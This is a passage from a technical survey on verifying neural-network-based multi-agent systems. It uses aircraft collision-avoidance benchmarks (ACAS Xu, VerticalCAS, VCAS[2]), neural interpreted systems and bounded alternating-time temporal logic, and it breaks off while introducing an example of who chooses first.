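# Verifying Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Perception: Bounded Strategic Logic and the Aircraft Collision-Avoidance Benchmarks

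## Collision-avoidance networks and what it means to verify them

In a multi-agent system with neural perception, each agent observes its surroundings through a neural network and then chooses an action by explicit rules. Verifying such a system means proving what its agents can bring about or prevent within a given number of steps. Much of this work uses the airborne collision avoidance system as an example. This onboard computer tracks nearby aircraft and, in the last minute before a possible collision, issues an advisory, which is a manoeuvre instruction to the pilot such as "climb".

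Large airliners have carried one such system, TCAS, since the 1990s. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) traces the American requirement to two mid-air collisions over California, in 1978 and 1986. TCAS projects both flight paths forward in straight lines and applies a large set of hand-written rules. It has made flying safer, but it raises many nuisance alerts in busy airspace, and even a small change to its rules needs long analysis. Its successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table of scores computed in advance. ACAS Xa is the version for large manned aircraft. ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft and can also advise turns.

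### One encounter, second by second

When two aircraft are on converging paths, the one whose system is under study is called the ownship, and the other is called the intruder. The ownship's equipment sends a query to the intruder's transponder. The reply contains the intruder's altitude, and the delay before it arrives gives the distance. Tracking software uses these noisy measurements to estimate where both aircraft are and how they are moving.

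VerticalCAS, a simplified research system, is the easiest example to follow. In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) describe an encounter by four variables: the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship (h), the ownship's climb rate, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation (τ), and the previous advisory. The intruder flies level. The system issues one of nine advisories every second.

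Suppose the intruder is 200 ft below, the ownship is descending at 500 ft/min, τ is 20 seconds, and the system issues CL1500, "climb at 1500 ft/min or more". In the model, the pilot accelerates upwards at between a quarter and a third of g until the aircraft complies. One second later, the ownship has descended another 3 to 4 ft, its climb rate is between about −17 and +144 ft/min, and τ is 19 seconds. The system uses these new values and its previous advisory, CL1500, to choose the next one. Full compliance with the first advisory would take three to four seconds, so the advisory may change several times before the aircraft reaches the required climb rate.

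Because the pilot can choose the acceleration, one state leads to a range of next states, and the range widens with every step. If the intruder also has a collision-avoidance system and a pilot who responds to it, the range must cover every combination of both pilots' choices.

The event to avoid is a near mid-air collision (NMAC), which occurs when two aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and less than 100 ft apart vertically. Katz and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in ten NMACs are actual collisions, but the definition is still convenient because it lets a simulator treat aircraft as points. In VerticalCAS, τ already accounts for the horizontal condition, so an NMAC occurs if h is within 100 ft of zero when τ reaches zero.

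### Why networks replaced the table in prototypes

The optimisation behind ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model with states, actions, a probability for each possible next state, and a reward at each step. The actions are the advisories. The rewards are mostly penalties: a heavy one for a collision and lighter ones for alerting at all or for reversing an earlier advisory. Dynamic programming works backwards from the moment of collision and gives every advisory *a* in every state *s* a score:

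Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here R is the immediate reward, T is the probability of moving to state s′, and γ is a discount factor. The sum runs over next states, and the maximum runs over next advisories a′. In flight, the system looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the best score.

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the full ACAS Xu table for turn advisories at hundreds of gigabytes. Downsampling it by a factor of 180 left 120 million states with five scores each, which still took up over 2 GB. Because certifying new avionics hardware is slow and expensive, they wanted a version that would run on the old hardware, and they judged that less than 120 MB would be small enough.

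A neural network can replace the table if it produces nearly the same scores. The first large network took 2.4 MB and chose a different advisory from the table in about 2% of states, but it ran 50 times slower than a table lookup. Dividing the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and τ (in ACAS Xu, the time until vertical separation is lost), brought the running time to just under the table's, because only one small network has to run for a given state. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had an NMAC probability of 1.451 × 10⁻⁴, against 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ for the table. If all encounters count equally, that is a difference of about 20 NMACs, which is best treated as a tie. The networks reversed their advisories slightly more often than the table did.

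This work has not put neural networks into certified aircraft systems. The version of ACAS X that regulators have accepted uses the table, and Katz and colleagues mention the networks only as research on compressing it. VerticalCAS is even further from a certified system. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, state that it is not the ACAS Xa that real aircraft will carry. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, call VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart proofs of concept, and note that the full ACAS specifications have state spaces up to 10,000 times larger.

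*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) directly compares five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks with the certified tables. The networks agreed with the table in 92–99% of states where its advisory was "clear of conflict" (no manoeuvre needed), but in only 57–70% of states where it called for a turn. Boniol and colleagues treat this as a weakness of neural approximation. Some of the disagreement may instead come from a change of tables, since the networks were trained on an early prototype. The large network of 2018 reproduced 90–94% of the turn advisories in its own training table. Whatever the cause, proving a property of these networks does not establish that the certified system has it.

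The storage argument has also weakened. Boniol and colleagues encoded the certified tables exactly, as decision diagrams (graphs that merge repeated patterns of decisions), and shrank five tables of 944 MB each to about 12 MB in total. The diagrams keep only the winning advisory, without the scores needed to handle several intruders at once. But for a single intruder, compression no longer requires a network. The research networks matter today mainly as benchmarks, because they are small, public and trained for a realistic task, and their wrong outputs are easy to interpret.

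### What a ReLU network computes

All the networks discussed here are feed-forward ReLU networks. Numbers enter at one end and pass through a sequence of layers without ever looping back. Each hidden layer turns its input vector xᵢ into

xᵢ₊₁ = max(0, Wᵢxᵢ + bᵢ)

where training fixes the weight matrix Wᵢ and the vector bᵢ, and the maximum acts on each entry separately. This clipping at zero is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The final layer omits the clipping and produces one score per advisory.

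Each unit is therefore either off, with output zero, or on, in which case it passes its input through unchanged. For any fixed choice of which units are on, the whole network is a single linear function. The network is therefore piecewise-linear, made up of finitely many linear pieces joined at their edges. Picking the best-scoring advisory adds only linear comparisons.

This makes exact proofs possible but computationally demanding. A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ conceivable on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most correspond to no real input, but a verifier still has to rule them out.

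### Testing, open-loop proof and closed-loop proof

Testing runs a system on chosen or random cases and counts the failures. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a solver of the same name and applied it to the ACAS Xu networks, mentions 1.5 million simulated encounters as the earlier approach to certification. Because the inputs are continuous, any finite sample leaves gaps between its points. Rare failures are a further problem because, as Katz and colleagues point out, plain simulation needs billions of encounters to estimate an NMAC probability of one in a billion.

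Verification covers every case in a stated set at once and ends in a proof, a counterexample, or no answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) defines a verification instance as a network, a condition on its inputs and outputs, and a time limit. Inconclusive results are common in practice, sometimes because the time limit is reached. They can also arise because some methods save time by computing a set somewhat larger than the true set of outcomes. The system is safe if this larger set contains no unsafe state, but if it does contain one, that state may be a real outcome or may have been added by the approximation.

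An open-loop property holds if, for every input x in a set X, a single network's output N(x) lies in a set Y. It does not involve the passage of time. One ACAS Xu property, for example, is that the network advises "strong right" when the intruder is near and approaching from the left. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties sanity checks. They should hold, but proving them does not establish that the aircraft stay apart.

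Showing that the system avoids near mid-air collisions (NMACs) requires a closed-loop property, which accounts for how the network's output changes the world and therefore the network's next input. Let N(s) be the advisory the network gives in state s, and let g(s, a) be the set of states that can follow s after advisory a, given everything the pilot might do. A run of the system is a sequence in which each state s is followed by a state in g(s, N(s)). The safety claim is that no run from a given set of starting states ever reaches an NMAC.

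Neither kind of property implies the other. A network can pass a list of open-loop checks and still cause a collision through a series of individually reasonable advisories. It can also issue an advisory that would be fatal if the pilot kept following it, then correct it a second later without harm. Julian and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of property in their work on safe regions. They call an advisory "safeable" if a later advisory can still prevent a collision, and they argue that a system which issues a safeable advisory whenever one exists will avoid every intruder that starts in a safeable position. This reduces a claim about behavior over time to a claim about single outputs, which a tool like Reluplex can check.

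A closed-loop proof applies to real flight only to the extent that its model g is accurate. The basic VerticalCAS model assumes exact sensor readings, an intruder in level flight and a pilot who responds at once, whereas the TCAS logic allows the pilot five seconds to react. Julian and Kochenderfer also study pilot delay and sensor error, but each enlarges the set of possible next states and makes the proof harder.

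When both aircraft make choices, we can ask not only whether any run reaches an NMAC, but also whether the ownship's pilot can choose accelerations that lead to safety whatever the intruder's pilot does. This second question concerns a strategic property, which requires a model in which each pilot is a separate agent and a logic that can express which agents can force which outcomes.

### Three families of networks

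The table compares the networks that the verification literature uses most in this setting.

| | ACAS Xu networks | VerticalCAS | VCAS[2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described by | *Reluplex* | Julian and Kochenderfer | Akintunde and colleagues |
| Advisories | 5, horizontal turns | 9, vertical | 9, vertical, for each aircraft |
| Number of networks | 45, one per previous advisory and value of τ | 9, one per previous advisory | 9 for each aircraft |
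| Inputs to each network | 5: distance, two angles, two speeds | 3: relative altitude, ownship climb rate, τ | 4: relative altitude, both climb rates, τ |
| Hidden layers | 6 of 50 units | 5 of 20 units | 7 of 45 units |
| ReLU units per network | 300 | 100 | 315 |
| Best advisory has the | lowest score | highest score | highest score |

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues introduced VCAS[2] in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, a paper at the 2020 conference on knowledge representation (KR). They gave the intruder its own VerticalCAS and let it climb and descend. Its inputs describe the same encounter from the intruder's side, with the sign of h reversed and the two climb rates swapped.

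All of their strategic results are about these VerticalCAS networks, not ACAS Xu. The names are easy to confuse, partly because all these systems descend from ACAS X. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), a report on the annual competition for closed-loop verifiers, introduces VerticalCAS as a "closed-loop variant" of ACAS X. The ACAS Xu networks have also been studied in closed loop, including in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), but they take different inputs and issue different manoeuvres, and no result carries over from one family to the other. HorizontalCAS, which has 40 networks for turn advisories, is also distinct from ACAS Xu.

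The name "VerticalCAS" refers to several sets of networks. The version in the table, with five layers of 20 units, is the one used in the closed-loop competition. In their later 2019 paper, Julian and Kochenderfer used five layers of 25 units, which reduced a 1.22 GB lookup table to 103 KB and matched its advisory 94.9% of the time. The safe-regions paper uses four-input networks with six layers of 45 units. These are the closest to the VCAS[2] networks, though Akintunde and colleagues report seven layers. Running times from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even when the benchmark has the same name.

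Two simplifications in VCAS[2] affect how to read its results. First, the two aircraft's systems work independently, whereas real TCAS and ACAS X units coordinate. One aircraft picks its manoeuvre first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb". Second, Akintunde and colleagues count a state as an NMAC whenever the altitudes are within 100 ft, whatever the value of τ. Their encounters begin 25 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation and run for at most five steps, so "safe" means that the aircraft are more than 100 ft apart in altitude while the loss of horizontal separation is still at least 20 seconds away.

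### Feet per minute, not feet per second

The number in an advisory such as CL1500 is in feet per minute. Julian and Kochenderfer's original description gives both climb rates and advisory targets in that unit. The safe-regions paper gives climb rates in feet per second, from −100 to 100, but targets in feet per minute. The later 2019 paper gives the same climb-rate range as ±6000 feet per minute.

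Some later papers confuse feet per minute with feet per second. Sasaki and colleagues list advisories such as "Climb at least 1500 ft/s", which is faster than sound. Akintunde and colleagues label the climb rates of VCAS[2] as feet per second but give them a range of ±2500, which is the original range in feet per minute. The label fits their equations, which add an acceleration in feet per second squared, over one second, directly to the climb rate at each step. It also fits the aircraft's initial climb rates of −5 and +5. The range seems to have been copied from the original without conversion.

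Anyone rebuilding the benchmark has to divide the advisory targets by 60 before comparing them with a climb rate in ft/s, so the target for CL1500 becomes 25 ft/s. At the accelerations in the original model, a pilot starting from level flight reaches that rate in two to three seconds. Without the conversion, the target would be 1500 ft/s, which would take more than two minutes to reach, and the networks only cover the last 40 seconds of an encounter.

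## A model of agents that perceive with networks and act by rules

In a neural interpreted system, each pilot can be a separate agent whose choices depend on a network's advisories. Akintunde and colleagues defined this model in the paper that introduced VCAS[2].

### The parts of the model

A neural interpreted system consists of agents, numbered 1 to K, and an environment E, which holds everything outside the agents. Each agent *a* has five components:

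- **Local states (Lₐ).** A local state is a pair. The private state changes by explicit rules, and the percept is the part that the agent's network writes. In VCAS[2] the agents are the two pilots. A pilot's private state is the aircraft's climb rate, and the percept is the latest advisory.
- **An observation function (obsₐ).** It takes the agent's local state and the environment's state and returns a new percept. A piecewise-linear network computes it, or a piecewise-linear combination of several networks.
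- **Actions (Actₐ).** This is a finite set. For a pilot, the actions are accelerations.
- **A protocol (protₐ).** It takes the local state and returns the actions open to the agent, of which there must be at least one.
- **A transition function (trₐ).** It takes the local state and everybody's actions, including the environment's, and returns the agent's next private state.

The environment has states, actions, a protocol and a transition function, but no percept or network. The protocol lets it choose actions, which a modeller could use to represent gusts of wind.

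A global state consists of the local states of all the agents and the state of the environment. The system also includes a set I of initial global states, which must be defined by linear constraints. This set may contain infinitely many states, such as one for every altitude in an interval. Finally, the system has a labelling V, which gives the global states in which each basic proposition, such as "safe", is true.

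The protocol depends only on the agent's own local state. In VCAS[2], a pilot's options therefore depend on the aircraft's climb rate and the latest advisory. The altitude difference affects those options only through the advisory.

### Choose, move, update, observe

Every time step runs through the same four stages:

1. **Choose.** Each agent, and the environment, picks an action that its protocol permits.
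2. **Move.** They all perform their actions at the same moment.
3. **Update.** The transition functions compute the new private states and the new state of the environment. The percepts stay as they were.
4. **Observe.** Each network receives the new environment state, the agent's new private state and the old percept. Its output becomes the new percept.

In symbols, if agent *a* has private state prv and percept per, and the joint action is (α₁, …, α_K, α_E), then

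prv′ = trₐ((prv, per), α₁, …, α_K, α_E)

per′ = obsₐ((prv′, per), ℓ′_E)

where ℓ′_E is the updated environment state.

A feed-forward network has no memory, so the model feeds the old percept back in as an input. A collision-avoidance system needs its previous advisory, at least to avoid reversing it without cause. Since observation comes last in each cycle, an advisory first affects the pilot's action in the next cycle, and the modeller has to supply the first advisory as part of the initial state.

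Only the first stage involves choice. Once the agents and the environment have chosen their actions, there is exactly one next global state. If each of the two pilots can choose between two accelerations and the environment has no choice, a state has at most four successors, even though the system has infinitely many states.

### Where the network sits

Ordinary interpreted systems, a standard model of multi-agent systems since the 1980s, have the same local states, protocols and joint actions, but a programmer writes every part of them as explicit rules. Some earlier versions gave the agents a perception module, which was also symbolic.

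Adding a network makes even basic propositions harder to check. Kouvaros explains in *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* that a tool can evaluate a basic proposition at a symbolic state in constant time. In a neural interpreted system, the tool has to work out what the networks can output over a possibly infinite set of inputs, which is an NP-complete problem.

In other models, the network is the whole controller. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent with no state of its own, whose protocol is a network or a combination of networks. The protocol maps the environment's state to an action, and the environment then moves to one of several possible next states. The paper applies this model to VerticalCAS with one equipped aircraft. The advisory is the agent's action,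 and the pilot's response is part of the environment, with up to three possible accelerations at each step.

The neural interpreted system instead treats the aircraft's pilot as the agent, the advisory as a percept, and the acceleration as the action. This makes little difference for one aircraft, and the newer model can represent the older one as a system with a single agent. It matters with two aircraft because, if both pilots' responses were part of the environment, the model would give a single set of possible next states, without recording which differences between them depend on the ownship's pilot. We could then ask whether every future is safe or whether some future is, but not what one pilot can bring about regardless of what the other does.

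### VCAS[2] in full

Six variables describe a global state of VCAS[2]:

| Variable | Meaning | Range | Where it is stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | intruder's altitude minus ownship's, in ft | −3000 to 3000 | environment |
| ḣ_own | ownship's climb rate, in ft/s | −2500 to 2500 | environment and ownship's pilot |
| ḣ_int | intruder's climb rate, in ft/s | −2500 to 2500 | environment and intruder's pilot |
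| τ | time until loss of horizontal separation, in s | 0 to 40 | environment |
| ad_own | latest advisory to the ownship | 1 to 9 | ownship's pilot |
| ad_int | latest advisory to the intruder | 1 to 9 | intruder's pilot |

Each climb rate appears twice because the pilot's protocol needs it, as do the altitude update and the networks. Both copies follow the same rule, so they stay equal.

A pilot has eleven possible actions: accelerations of 0, ±3, ±7.33, ±9.33, ±9.7 and ±11.7 ft/s². If the climb rate already satisfies the latest advisory, the protocol permits only zero acceleration. Otherwise, the pilot chooses from a set that depends on the advisory. Akintunde and colleagues set the action choice factor, the number of actions open to an agent at each step, to two. Their paper does not list which accelerations go with which advisory, so anyone rebuilding the benchmark would have to look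 for that in the code of their tool, VENMAS.

With a time step of one second, the update stage is

ḣ′_own = ḣ_own + ḧ_own

ḣ′_int = ḣ_int + ḧ_int

h′ = h − (ḣ_own − ḣ_int) − ½(ḧ_own − ḧ_int)

τ′ = τ − 1

where ḧ_own and ḧ_int are the chosen accelerations. The third line is the school formula for motion under constant acceleration, applied to the difference between two aircraft. The environment has a single dummy action, so it never makes a real choice.

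The observation stage then computes the new advisories. Each aircraft has nine networks, f₁ to f₉, and its previous advisory selects one of them:

ad′_own = argmax f_{ad_own}(h′, ḣ′_own, ḣ′_int, τ′)

ad′_int = argmax f_{ad_int}(−h′, ḣ′_int, ḣ′_own, τ′)

Here argmax returns the number of the advisory with the highest score. Each network takes the other aircraft's relative altitude as its first input and the aircraft's own climb rate as its second, so the same nine networks work for both aircraft if the intruder's inputs are mirrored.

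Under the compliance rule, a pilot holds the chosen acceleration for a full second, so the aircraft usually overshoots its target. Suppose the ownship is descending at 5 ft/s, the advisory stays at CL1500 (25 ft/s), and the pilot accelerates at 9.33 ft/s² each time. After three steps the climb rate is 23 ft/s, just below the target. After four it is 32.3 ft/s, and the pilot then holds that rate until a new advisory requires a different one.

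All the experiments start with the ownship descending at 5 ft/s, the intruder climbing at 5 ft/s, τ at 25 seconds, and "clear of conflict" as both previous advisories. Only the altitude difference varies, lying within 2 ft of −30, 10, 50 or 90 ft. At 10, 50 and 90 ft, the intruder is above the ownship, so the aircraft are moving apart vertically. At −30 ft, the ownship is above, and without a manoeuvre the two would pass through the same altitude about three seconds later. In all four cases, the aircraft begin inside the 100 ft band that the model labels as an NMAC. The experiments therefore test whether the aircraft can be outside the band after a given number of steps, not whether aircraft that start well apart stay apart.

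### One step by hand

Take h = 50. If neither pilot accelerates,

h′ = 50 − (−5 − 5) − ½(0 − 0) = 60.

The gap grows by 10 ft because the ownship descends 5 ft and the intruder climbs 5 ft. If the ownship's pilot instead accelerates at −3 ft/s² and the intruder's at +3 ft/s²,

h′ = 50 − (−5 − 5) − ½(−3 − 3) = 63.

Suppose each pilot can choose −3 or +3. This gives four successors. The last column shows the altitude difference after one more second without acceleration.

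| Ownship's acceleration | Intruder's acceleration | h′ | New climb rates (ownship, intruder) | h one second later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | +3 | 63 | −8, +8 | 79 |
| −3 | −3 | 60 | −8, +2 | 70 |
| +3 | +3 | 60 | −2, +8 | 70 |
| +3 | −3 | 57 | −2, +2 | 61 |

The choices made in one second spread the outcomes over 6 ft, and the resulting climb rates widen the spread to 18 ft a second later. The two middle rows have the same altitude difference but different climb rates, so they are different states, and the networks may respond to them differently.

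In the first row, the ownship's network receives (63, −8, 8, 24) and the intruder's receives (−63, 8, −8, 24). Both aircraft use f₁ because both previous advisories were "clear of conflict". The next advisory depends on 315 ReLU units, so calculating it by hand is impractical.

A verifier also has to cover the whole initial interval from 48 to 52 ft. The first row's accelerations move it to 61–65 ft as a single interval. But f₁ may give one advisory at 61 ft and another at 65 ft, and from then on the verifier has to treat the two parts of the interval separately.

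If neither pilot accelerated, two aircraft that started exactly 50 ft apart would be 100 ft apart after five steps. That still counts as an NMAC, because the label includes the boundary.

### The piecewise-linear assumption

Everything in a neural interpreted system, including the protocols, transition functions and labelling, has to be piecewise-linear because the translation into mixed-integer programs depends on it.

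VCAS[2] meets the condition without any approximation of its equations. The time step is constant and the accelerations come from a short list, so the altitude update is linear. The compliance test, the choice of network and the choice of the best score are all case distinctions with linear conditions. Choosing the best score makes the output jump from one advisory to another. A single ReLU network is continuous and can't produce such a jump, which is one reason the definition allows combinations of networks.

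Many vehicles do not meet it. One example is the taxiing aircraft that Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, use as a case study. Its distance p from the centreline changes by

p′ = p + vδ sin θ

where θ is the heading error, v is a speed of 5 m/s and δ is a time step of 0.05 s. The sine is not piecewise-linear. Akintunde and colleagues point out that a piecewise-linear network can approximate such a function as closely as the modeller likes. That is true, but a proof then concerns the approximation. It applies to the original system only if the modeller bounds the error and includes it in the model.

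For the taxiing aircraft, replacing sin θ with θ at headings up to 10° misplaces the aircraft by at most 0.22 mm per step. Over the 320 steps of the case study this adds up to about 7 cm, on a runway whose edges are 10 m from the centreline. The final error could be larger than this sum, because a small shift in position changes what the camera records, which changes the steering. Subtracting 7 cm from the safety margin would therefore not guarantee safety. A sound method adds an unknown error of up to 0.22 mm at every step and proves safety for all its possible values. As long as the heading stays within 10°, the enlarged model includes every real run, and possibly some impossible ones.

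Neural interpreted systems cannot directly represent such an error. Their action sets are finite and each joint action leads to a single next state, so representing an error that can take any value in an interval at every step would require extending the definition.

Conversely, a piecewise-linear model can approximate the network. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark that pairs an image-based taxiing controller with such a model. The task is to check whether the network's output always lies within a stated margin of the model's. A proof would let a verifier replace the network with the simpler model plus the margin.

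In VCAS[2] the unbounded approximation is in the pilot model. A real pilot can choose any acceleration in a range, but the model allows only two values. The single-aircraft version similarly replaces the range between g/4 and g/3 for "do not descend" with three values, about 8.05, 9.39 and 10.73 ft/s². None of these is on the VCAS[2] list, so the pilots in the two benchmarks behave differently. Checking only the two ends of a range is not enough, because the system as a whole is not linear and an acceleration in between can lead to an advisory that neither end produces. A proof that all runs of VCAS[2] are safe would therefore cover only pilots who use the listed accelerations.

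### What "perception" means here

Akintunde and colleagues motivate their model with autonomous vehicles that interpret camera images through a network and then choose a steering angle by explicit rules. The networks in VCAS[2] instead receive the exact values of the altitude difference, both climb rates and the time to loss of separation, and they return an advisory, which is already a decision about what to do. In a real aircraft, the transponder and tracking software handle perception.

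"Perception" in this benchmark therefore refers to the network's place in the formal model, where it computes the part of the local state called the percept. Akinwande and colleagues would class VCAS[2] as state-based, meaning that the sensor passes on the true state unchanged. The strategic results for VCAS[2] show that a verifier can handle networks in this position, but they are not evidence about networks that have to recognise anything.

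A modeller could add some sensor error within the definition by letting the environment choose among a few error values at each step, or by adding a variable for a constant bias whose initial value lies in an interval. VCAS[2] includes neither kind of error.

### Cameras in the closed loop

A verifier has no formula for the image that a camera will record in a given state. Recent studies have replaced the camera with either a table of measured error rates or a learned model that generates images.

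*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) replaces both the camera and the neural network with a table of probabilities. The system separates perception from action, as a neural interpreted system does. TaxiNet, a 24-layer Boeing network, uses a picture to estimate an aircraft's distance and angle from the taxiway's centreline, and a separate controller steers. For each true state, Watson and colleagues counted how often TaxiNet gave each estimate on a set of recorded images, and used these frequencies as the probabilities.

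The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. In the dark, it was wrong more than half the time about the heading of an aircraft that was on the centreline and pointing straight ahead. Watson and colleagues then computed the probability that an aircraft would stray too far from the centreline over two stretches of 20 steps, given at least a 0.9 probability that it started centred and straight. In the worst case, this probability was 0.030 if both stretches were bright and 0.551 if both were dark. Using a single table for all the images gave 0.307, which is too high for bright conditions and too low for dark ones.

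This method works for a network of any size because it doesn't use the network's internals. But the recorded images limit the accuracy of the probability it gives. It also draws a new estimate at every step from the same frequencies. A real shadow could cause errors for many frames in a row, and the table would not reflect that unless the shadow had its own category, as darkness does here.

Akinwande and colleagues kept the perception network and replaced only the camera, using another network to generate the images. In their emergency-braking case study, the perception network estimates the distance to an obstacle from an image, and a third network uses this estimate and the car's speed to set the brakes. The verifier divides the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and tries to reach a verdict on each cell that holds for every image the generator can produce.

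An earlier verifier had left 38% of the cells undecided on the greyscale version of this benchmark. Akinwande and colleagues settled all of them in 1,043 GPU-hours, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in each of the other 3,464. On a colour version with a new image generator, they settled over 80% of the cells in 550 GPU-hours, and nearly all of the rest were still unanalysed.

The colour version replaces the benchmark's original perception network, which uses attention, with a convolutional one that is easier to verify. A separate test with ten GPU-hours for each network verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the attention network's distance estimates had an average error of 0.17 m, less than half the convolutional network's 0.38 m.

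These proofs hold for the generated images. Akinwande and colleagues measured how closely those images match simulated camera frames, but no theorem relates the generator's images to a camera's. This gap is harder to close than the one for the sine function, where a line of calculus gives the largest possible error.

Researchers disagree about how much the generator's images of a given state should vary. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, use a generator that produces exactly one image for each state. They argue that the random inputs of earlier generators have no physical meaning and force the verifier to consider images that no camera would record. On their four benchmarks, a generator with random inputs made the computed safety margins 1.9 to 69 times less precise. Runs with their generator differed from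 runs with the original camera images by an average of 0.07% to 0.8% of the state range on three simple control tasks and 4.45% on a braking task.

Akinwande and colleagues object that using one image per state leaves out the variation that makes cameras difficult to handle. Their generator varies a few physical quantities, such as lighting, within stated limits. The objection seems strong for outdoor vehicles, given how much the TaxiNet results depended on light alone. A proof that uses one image per state covers only one set of conditions, however precise its margins are.

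The generator with one image per state fits more easily into a neural interpreted system. The generator and a perception network together map each state to a percept, as an observation function does, though any smooth output layers would need a piecewise-linear approximation. The model would have to represent varying light as a choice by the environment or as an extra state variable. All three camera studies involve a single vehicle, so none of them tests how two agents with cameras respond to each other.

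## What a group can bring about in k steps

Older temporal logics can express that every run of a system like VCAS[2] is safe, or that at least one run is, but not what one pilot can achieve alone. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) presents a logic, ATL, for stating what some agents can achieve whatever the rest do.

A game defines whether a group of agents A, called a coalition, can achieve a goal from a given state. In each round, a protagonist picks an action for each member of A, an antagonist then picks actions for all the other agents, and the system moves to its next state. The formula ⟪A⟫ψ is true if the protagonist can play so that the run satisfies ψ however the antagonist plays.

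One of their examples is a train outside a gate. The train can request entry, a controller can grant, refuse or delay the request, and a train with a grant can enter. Some run takes the train through the gate, but that does not show who can guarantee it. The train cannot guarantee it alone, because the controller may refuse every request. The train and the controller can guarantee it together, and the controller alone can guarantee that the train stays outside.

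### The bounded version

Plain ATL puts a single time operator, such as "next" or "always", after each coalition. The larger logic ATL* allows any combination of these operators, which makes formulas harder to check. On finite models, the time needed to check a formula grows linearly with its length in ATL and doubly exponentially in ATL*.

Akintunde and colleagues use a small part of ATL* in which every formula looks a fixed number of steps ahead. Without such a bound, verification of neural interpreted systems is undecidable. A formula of this bounded ATL* has one of these forms:

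- **p**, a basic proposition such as "safe".
- **φ ∨ ψ** or **φ ∧ ψ**, meaning "or" and "and".
- **⟪Γ⟫Xᵏφ**: the coalition Γ can bring about φ at step k.
- **⟦Γ⟧Xᵏφ**: the coalition Γ cannot prevent φ at step k.

Γ can be any set of agents and may include the environment. For a single step, the definitions are:

- ⟪Γ⟫Xφ is true at a state q if Γ has a joint action such that, for every joint action of the others, φ is true in the next state.
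- ⟦Γ⟧Xφ is true at q if, for every joint action of Γ, the others have a joint action such that φ is true in the next state.

The protocols must permit all these actions at q. For k steps, the same pair of choices repeats k times, so ⟪Γ⟫X³φ is equivalent to ⟪Γ⟫X⟪Γ⟫X⟪Γ⟫Xφ, and likewise for the other operator. The verification method relies on this equivalence, which means a tool has to handle only one step at a time.

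Akintunde and colleagues define the second operator so that ⟦Γ⟧Xᵏφ is true when, whatever Γ does, the other agents have a reply that makes φ hold at step k. They first paraphrase this as φ holding at step k "irrespective of the actions of the agents in group Γ", which sounds stronger, as if φ were bound to happen. Their later paraphrase for VCAS[2], that the intruder has no strategy to avoid a safe configuration, fits the definition better.

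The grammar has no negation sign, but ⟪Γ⟫Xφ is false exactly when ⟦Γ⟧X¬φ is true. In VCAS[2], the proposition "safe" is false exactly when "NMAC" is true. The negation of ⟪own⟫X² safe is therefore ⟦own⟧X² NMAC, which means that the ownship's pilot cannot prevent an NMAC at step 2.

A system satisfies a formula only if the formula is true at every initial state. If ⟪own⟫X² safe is false at just one altitude in an interval of starting altitudes, the check fails for the whole interval, although the pilot may still be able to reach safety from most of it.

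### Some next state, every next state, and "until"

The older branching-time logic CTL has an operator EX for "in some next state" and an operator AX for "in every next state". Both are special cases of the coalition operators. Because each joint action leads to a single next state, a coalition of everybody can choose the next state freely. Hence

EX φ = ⟪everybody⟫Xφ

AX φ = ⟦everybody⟧Xφ

The second line holds because the coalition of all agents cannot prevent φ only if φ is true in every state it could choose. In VCAS[2], that coalition is the two pilots. The earlier single-aircraft model was paired with a bounded form of CTL, which can express only these two extremes.

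Bounded ATL* also has a bounded "until". The formula ⟪Γ⟫(φ Uᵏ ψ) means that Γ can bring about ψ within k steps and keep φ true until then. It is an abbreviation:

⟪Γ⟫(φ U¹ ψ) = ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ⟪Γ⟫Xψ)

⟪Γ⟫(φ Uᵏ ψ) = ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ⟪Γ⟫X ⟪Γ⟫(φ Uᵏ⁻¹ ψ))

For k = 3 it unrolls to

ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ⟪Γ⟫X(ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ⟪Γ⟫X(ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ⟪Γ⟫Xψ)))))

The formula holds when either ψ is already true, or φ is true and Γ can move to a state where the formula holds with one step fewer. If φ is true everywhere, the formula means that Γ can reach ψ within k steps. The step at which Γ reaches ψ may depend on the other agents. For example, an intruder might be able to choose whether the aircraft become safe at step 1 or step 2, but not prevent both. The ownship's pilot can then guarantee safety within two steps, but not at either particular step.

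### Who chooses first

Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude, one step from meeting, and each pilot can only climb or descend. If one climbs and the other descends, they pass at a safe distance. If both climb or both descend, they stay at the same altitude and come too close.

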